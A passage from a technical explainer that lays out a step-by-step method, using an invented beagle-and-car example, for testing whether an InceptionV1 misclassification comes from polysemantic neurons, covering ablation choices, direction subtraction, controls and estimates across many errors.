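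| Singla and colleagues | Not shown: errors rise when the buckle neuron is nearly silent | Correlation only | No attempt | Missing evidence fits better |
| Singla and Feizi | Not shown: the check covered one class at a time | Shown for parts of the photograph, not for a neuron | No attempt | Context cues fit better |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Not shown for the directions behind the errors | Shown for directions | Partial: class scores improve, but the number of corrected labels is unknown | Context cues fit better |
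| Kowal and colleagues | Not shown: the hood resembles a rickshaw's | Suggested, without a measurement | No attempt | Visual resemblance and background fit better |
| Dreyer and colleagues (SemanticLens) | Not shown for the ox cues | Shown for cues in generated pictures | No attempt | Context cues fit better |

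## How to trace one car-and-dog error in InceptionV1

Nobody seems to have traced an InceptionV1 error to a polysemantic neuron, but the methods for trying exist. The mixture of cars and dogs in mixed4d is a good place to start, because anyone can read the weights behind it and it suggests which photographs the network can be expected to misclassify.

Suppose a photograph shows a beagle beside a parked car, and InceptionV1 labels it "basset". The photograph and all its measurements are invented. The aim is to find out whether the car's effect on the dog-detecting neurons changed the label from "beagle" to "basset".

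### 1. Check the confusion table

A confusion table has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the photographs with that combination. If cars interfere with the dog neurons, the network should mistake cars for dogs more often than it confuses other pairs of unrelated classes. A similar excess of confusion between cars and cats would suggest that neuron 4e:55 is involved.

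Roughly a tenth of the ImageNet classes are dogs, so even a random wrong answer would often be a dog. A fairer baseline is the share of errors on other large objects, such as boats and furniture, that are dog labels. Suppose the network misclassifies 150 of 500 car photographs, and 2% of its errors on boats and furniture are dogs. At that rate, we would expect 3 cars to be labelled as dogs. Chance alone would give 6 or more about 8% of the time, but 9 or more only about 0.4% of the time, so 6 would be weak evidence of a link between cars and dogs and 9 would be stronger.

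The table can also miss the effect. The beagle labelled "basset" is counted in a cell for two dog breeds, along with many mistakes that have nothing to do with cars. To find such cases, the investigator can split the dog photographs by whether a car is visible and compare how often the network names the wrong breed in each group. The labels that Volkov and colleagues published help with this split because they cover several objects per photograph. The two groups should match in how large the dog is and how much of it is hidden.

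### 2. Discard label faults

The next step is to discard photographs with wrong labels. The newer labels resolve many of these cases, though telling a beagle from a young basset may require someone who knows dogs.

The investigator should drop a photograph only if the network's answer names something that is really in it. Dropping every photograph with two labelled objects would remove the beagle, along with most other photographs in which a car could interfere with a dog. The investigator should decide which photographs to drop before measuring any neurons, because afterwards they may be tempted to keep a doubtful one that seems to support the theory.

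### 3. Measure the neuron's effect on the margin

The neuron's effect is the margin before ablation minus the margin after it. The main choice is what replaces the neuron's activity: zero at all 196 positions of its grid (zero ablation), its average over a reference set of photographs (mean ablation), or its activity on another photograph (resample ablation).

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero. They studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and didn't retrain it afterwards. The four most important neurons for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from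 guessing. But accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

Removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy, so *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured the drop for each class separately. Tracing a single error requires measuring the difference between the car and dog scores on that photograph, which can change even when the predicted label doesn't.

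Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used the mean instead of zero. They reasoned that zeros change the average signal that later layers receive, while the mean keeps that average and still removes the information about the image. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly notes that in language models, zero is an arbitrary value that may not be neutral.

The choice of replacement values can change the conclusion. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) studied registers, which are extra slots that some image models use for information not tied to any place in the picture. Setting one model's registers to zero lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with averages, matched random noise or registers from other images left accuracy at 62.0% or 62.1%. Accuracy fell with zeros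 because they put the model in a state it never normally enters; it depended on plausible register values, but not on the values for that particular image.

This may be less of a problem in InceptionV1 because its neurons end in a ReLU, which makes zero an ordinary value at any one position. To check whether zero is also ordinary over the whole grid, the investigator can count the photographs on which a dog neuron is zero, or nearly zero, everywhere. If there are hardly any, a result from zero ablation needs support from the other two methods.

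Mean ablation works better here with reference photographs that contain neither cars nor dogs. An average over photographs of cars would put back the car response that the ablation is supposed to remove, and an average over all of ImageNet would include many dogs. The mean can also produce a pattern that may never occur on a real photograph. If a neuron has a value of 9.8 at 20 positions and zero at the other 176, its average over the grid is 1, and setting it to 1 everywhere creates a faint response across the whole picture.

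Resampling avoids this because the replacement is a pattern that the neuron really produced. But the result depends on which photograph supplied it, so the investigator should average over many. If the two photographs are independent, the squared difference between their activities is on average twice the squared difference from the mean, so the typical change is about 1.4 times as large as when the mean is the replacement.

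A fourth option is to search for the constant that least harms the network's performance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports that zero, mean and resample ablation typically did far more damage than this constant on simple language tasks. Much of that damage therefore came from disruption rather than the loss of useful information. For the beagle, disruption could also lower the score for "basset" and be mistaken for a correction.

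It is probably best to run zero, mean and resample ablation and check whether they agree. It also helps to check the ranking of the classes, because a smaller margin can reflect only a loss of confidence. If an ablation shrank every score by 20%, the margin would fall from 1.5 to 1.2, but the ranking would stay the same.

#### When several neurons carry the same signal

Removing one neuron may understate the car's effect, because the network spreads the car signal over several dog neurons. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing pairs of units harmed classification more than the combined harm from removing each unit alone. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found a much larger gap for whole blocks of layers in a modern image classifier, where removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4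 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Backup components are particularly hard to find because they may do little until another component is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well different methods find them in a small language model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ablating one component at a time scored 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the value used to replace the component. A method that ablates components together scored 0.94 to 0.97.

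Ghorbani and Zou handled such interactions with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit. It averages a neuron's effect over every possible order of removing the neurons in the group. Suppose removing either of two neurons lowers the margin by 0.2, but removing both lowers it by 1.4. Each neuron has an effect of 0.2 when removed first and 1.2 when removed second, so its Shapley value is 0.7. Single ablations would account for only 0.4 of the total effect of 1.4.

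With the three dog neurons that Olah and colleagues linked to, the investigator has only eight combinations to run. With 20 neurons the number is over a million, so the investigator would have to sample the orders, as Ghorbani and Zou did.

### 4. Locate the response on the car

The dog neurons should respond to the beagle, so their activity alone doesn't show whether the car also contributed to it. The investigator has to find out which object caused each part of the response.

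Bau and colleagues located a neuron's responses by enlarging its grid of activations to the size of the image and marking where the activation was in the neuron's top 1% across the dataset. They then compared the marked areas with object outlines drawn by a separate program. For the beagle photograph, the investigator could outline the dog and the car and add up the neuron's activation inside each. The 1% threshold is too strict here, because a car may produce only a moderate response in a neuron that mainly detects dogs.

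A response at the car's position might still come from the dog, because each position in mixed4d receives information from a large area of the photograph and the beagle is standing next to the car. Covering one object at a time is a better test. If the response near the car remains when the dog is covered but disappears when the car is covered, the car probably caused it.

These edits need controls too. When Gupta and Kumar swapped image patches in ResNet-50, they also put a matching patch in the wrong place and changed an unrelated part of the image. Neither change raised activity the way a matching patch in the right place did. For the beagle, a similar control would be to cover an area of pavement as large as the car.

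A further check is to set the car neuron 4c:447 to zero. Because it feeds the dog neurons, this should weaken their response near the car and leave their response to the dog mostly intact. If the response near the car hardly changes, it came through other neurons, perhaps because something on the car looks like a dog.

### 5. Remove only the car's part

The investigator now has to subtract what the car added to the dog neurons and keep their evidence for the beagle.

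A simple way to estimate the car's contribution is to average the dog neurons' activity at the positions of cars in photographs without dogs, then subtract their average activity at similar positions without cars. This gives a car direction with one entry for each dog neuron. It is harder to decide how much of that direction to subtract from the neurons' activity on the beagle photograph.

Suppose there are two dog neurons. Each unit of car adds (0.6, 0.8) to their activity, and each unit of dog adds (1, 0). With a dog at strength 10 and a car at strength 5, their activity is (13, 4). The obvious method is to take the dot product with the car direction:

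13 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 11

This is more than twice the car's true strength, because the dog's activity overlaps with the car direction. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (6.4, −4.8). That removes over a third of the evidence for the dog and gives the second neuron a negative value, which its ReLU cannot produce.

The mistake is to use the same direction to store the car and to read it. Shi and colleagues treat these as separate choices, and point out that a different readout can respond differently to the same activity. Here the readout (0, 1.25) gives 1 for each unit of car and 0 for any amount of dog. Applied to (13, 4), it gives 5 units of car. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (10, 0), which is what the dog alone would have produced.

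A real layer has many more features than this, and a readout is unlikely to exclude all the others perfectly. But it can estimate the car's strength from the whole layer, including neurons in mixed4d that mainly detect cars. The investigator can then subtract the car's part from the dog neurons only. This leaves the evidence for the car in the other neurons unchanged, so any change in the margin comes from the mixing.

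Another method, which needs no fitted direction, is to set 4c:447 to zero, record the new values of the dog neurons, and put those values into an otherwise unaltered run of the network. This removes everything the dog neurons receive from 4c:447, but it may leave some car signal that reaches them from other neurons in mixed4c.

#### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder could supply the car direction, but its imperfect reconstruction can also change the label. In the beagle photograph, replacing the layer's activity with the reconstruction might by itself lower the margin from 1.5 to 0.4. Removing a feature that contributes only 0.5 would then correct the label, although it would not in the original network.

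To avoid this, the investigator can subtract only the car feature's contribution from the original activity, which leaves everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct unchanged. The subtraction could still miss part of the car signal if that part is in the unreconstructed activity or in other features. A failure to correct the error would therefore be weak evidence against mixing.

The autoencoder should also cover the whole layer, since features can spread across branches.

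#### Choosing the direction in advance

The direction must come from photographs other than the one being investigated, because for almost any error, trying enough directions will turn up one that corrects it. If an autoencoder has 10,000 features and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of correcting the label by accident, about ten will do so. One of those ten may well have example photographs that make it look like a car feature.

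Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to control such accidents in a small language model by testing which of 512 features predicted whether a film review was positive. For each feature, a program made a decoy that had similar correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to whether the review was positive. A feature counted as a discovery only if it predicted this better than its decoy by a set margin. Enkhbayar chose the margin so that at most about 10% of discoveries should be false, and 129 features passed.

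Enkhbayar treats the other 383 as noise, but a strict test rejects some real features too. The decoys also depend on the assumption that feature activations follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero.

As a simpler safeguard, Bau and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on training photographs, then measured the effect of removing them on photographs held back for testing. The investigator could likewise fit the car direction on training photographs and write down which neurons and positions the removal will change before applying the removal to the beagle photograph. Any errors used to choose between directions shouldn't count in the final result.

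### 6. Replace the background and the texture

To test for a context cue, the investigator pastes the beagle and the car onto different backgrounds, including another street as a control. The car has to stay because the suspected interference comes from it. To test for a texture cue, the investigator can smooth the car's surface while keeping its outline and parts.

These edits can also change the dog neurons, so a fall in the margin doesn't automatically favour the rival explanation. Combining each edit with the removal from step 5 helps to separate them. Suppose a new background lowers the margin by 0.3 and removing the car's part lowers it by 2.1. If the two together lower it by 2.4, the background had its own effect. If they lower it by only 2.1, the background probably acted through the same signal, perhaps because the street made the car easier to detect. (The scores don't have to add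 up this neatly, because later layers have their own ReLUs.)

A third edit replaces the car with an object of the same size that shouldn't activate the dog neurons, such as a large crate. If the network still predicts "basset", the car's signal probably isn't the cause.

### 7. Compare with random directions

The removal passes the correction test only if it does more than a random change of the same size. Kousar and Zia made this kind of comparison on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. For each block of layers, they calculated the change that mean ablation would make, then applied ten random changes of exactly the same size, each made by shuffling the original change's values among the channels.

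In the smallest version of MambaVision, real and shuffled ablations did almost the same damage. Removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the real and shuffled results differed by less than 0.05 points when averaged over the blocks. The damage depended mostly on where the change was made, so it revealed little about what the blocks had computed. In DeiT-Small, however, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. A shuffled control is therefore needed to tell whether an ablation is informative in a given network.

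Shuffling works less well for a few dog neurons, because three values have only six possible orders, including the original. The investigator could shuffle the change across all the channels of mixed4d instead, but this may put large values into channels that normally have low activity. Kousar and Zia had the same concern and also tried flipping the signs of random channels, which keeps each channel's change at its usual size. However, about half of the channels then change exactly as in the real ablation. Shuffling and sign flipping can both produce negative activity in InceptionV1. Setting those values to zero makes the change smaller, so the investigator should rescale it afterwards.

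Random changes may also be too weak a control. Ghorbani and Zou removed the 20 most important of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, and accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Subtracting any direction the network uses will probably have more effect than subtracting a random one. A stricter control is to subtract another real feature, such as a boat direction fitted in the same way, by the same amount from the same neurons. If this corrects the label just as well, the car feature isn't a good explanation of the error.

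The measurements on the beagle might look like this:

| Change | Fall in margin | New margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5 | Basset |
| One dog neuron set to zero | 0.9 | 0.6 | Basset |
| Car's part removed from all dog neurons | 2.1 | −0.6 | Beagle |
| Random direction of the same size | 0.2 | 1.3 | Basset |
| New background with the same dog and car | 0.3 | 1.2 | Basset |

Zeroing one neuron lowers the margin by more than half but doesn't change the label, so this step alone passes the effect test but fails the correction test. Removing the car's part from all the dog neurons restores "beagle" if no third class now scores higher. The 2.1 fall in the margin is also about ten times the effect of the random direction and seven times that of the new background.

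Given these results, the error would pass the response, effect and correction tests if step 4 had also located the response on the car. It would pass the rivals test if smoothing the car, replacing it with a crate and removing a boat direction also had little effect. The result would still apply to only one photograph.

### 8. Repeat over many errors

To find out how often mixing matters, the investigator applies the same removal to every error of the same kind. The validation set may have too few of these errors, since only about 100 of its photographs show both a dog and a car, by the rough estimate given earlier. The training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so it should have roughly 25 times as many that show both, but the network was trained on them and its errors there may be unusual. The investigator can't include the photographs used to fit the car direction.

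Suppose this yields 400 errors in which the photograph shows a car and the wrong answer is a dog breed. Removing the car's part corrects 24 of them, or 6%. Removing random directions of the same size corrects 6, or 1.5%. The difference, 4.5 percentage points, is the best estimate of the share of errors corrected by removing the car's signal rather than just by disturbing the network.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 7 points if none of the 6 photographs corrected by random directions are among the 24. It also applies only to this kind of error. The 18 additional corrections would be a tiny share of the network's errors on the training set, and other mixtures might cause more errors or none.

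The share could also be too low, because it leaves out errors where the car contributed but wasn't decisive, and errors where the fitted direction captured only part of the car's signal.

The investigator should then test the same change on photographs that the network classified correctly, and count how many it now gets wrong. InceptionV1 gets about 35,000 of the validation photographs right, so misclassifying just 0.1% of them would add 35 errors. Ghorbani and Zou saw a similar trade-off when they removed the 16 filters of Inception-v3 that adversarial attacks exploited most. The original attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 74% to 67%.

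Removing the car's signal may make the network misclassify photographs it had classified correctly. This doesn't disprove the trace, since the signal might cause one error and help elsewhere, such as in telling a dog in a car from a dog on a sofa. It would be more worrying if the removal broke correct answers with small margins as often as it corrected errors with small margins, because a disturbance unrelated to the car would do the same.

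The strongest evidence would be a correct prediction about a change the explanation wasn't fitted to. Shi and colleagues put explanations that meet this standard at the top of their scale of claims about features. If cars interfere with dog neurons locally, moving the car away from the beagle should gradually lower the margin, and a van with the same wheels and windows should have nearly the same effect as the original car. The investigator can write down both predictions before editing the photograph.
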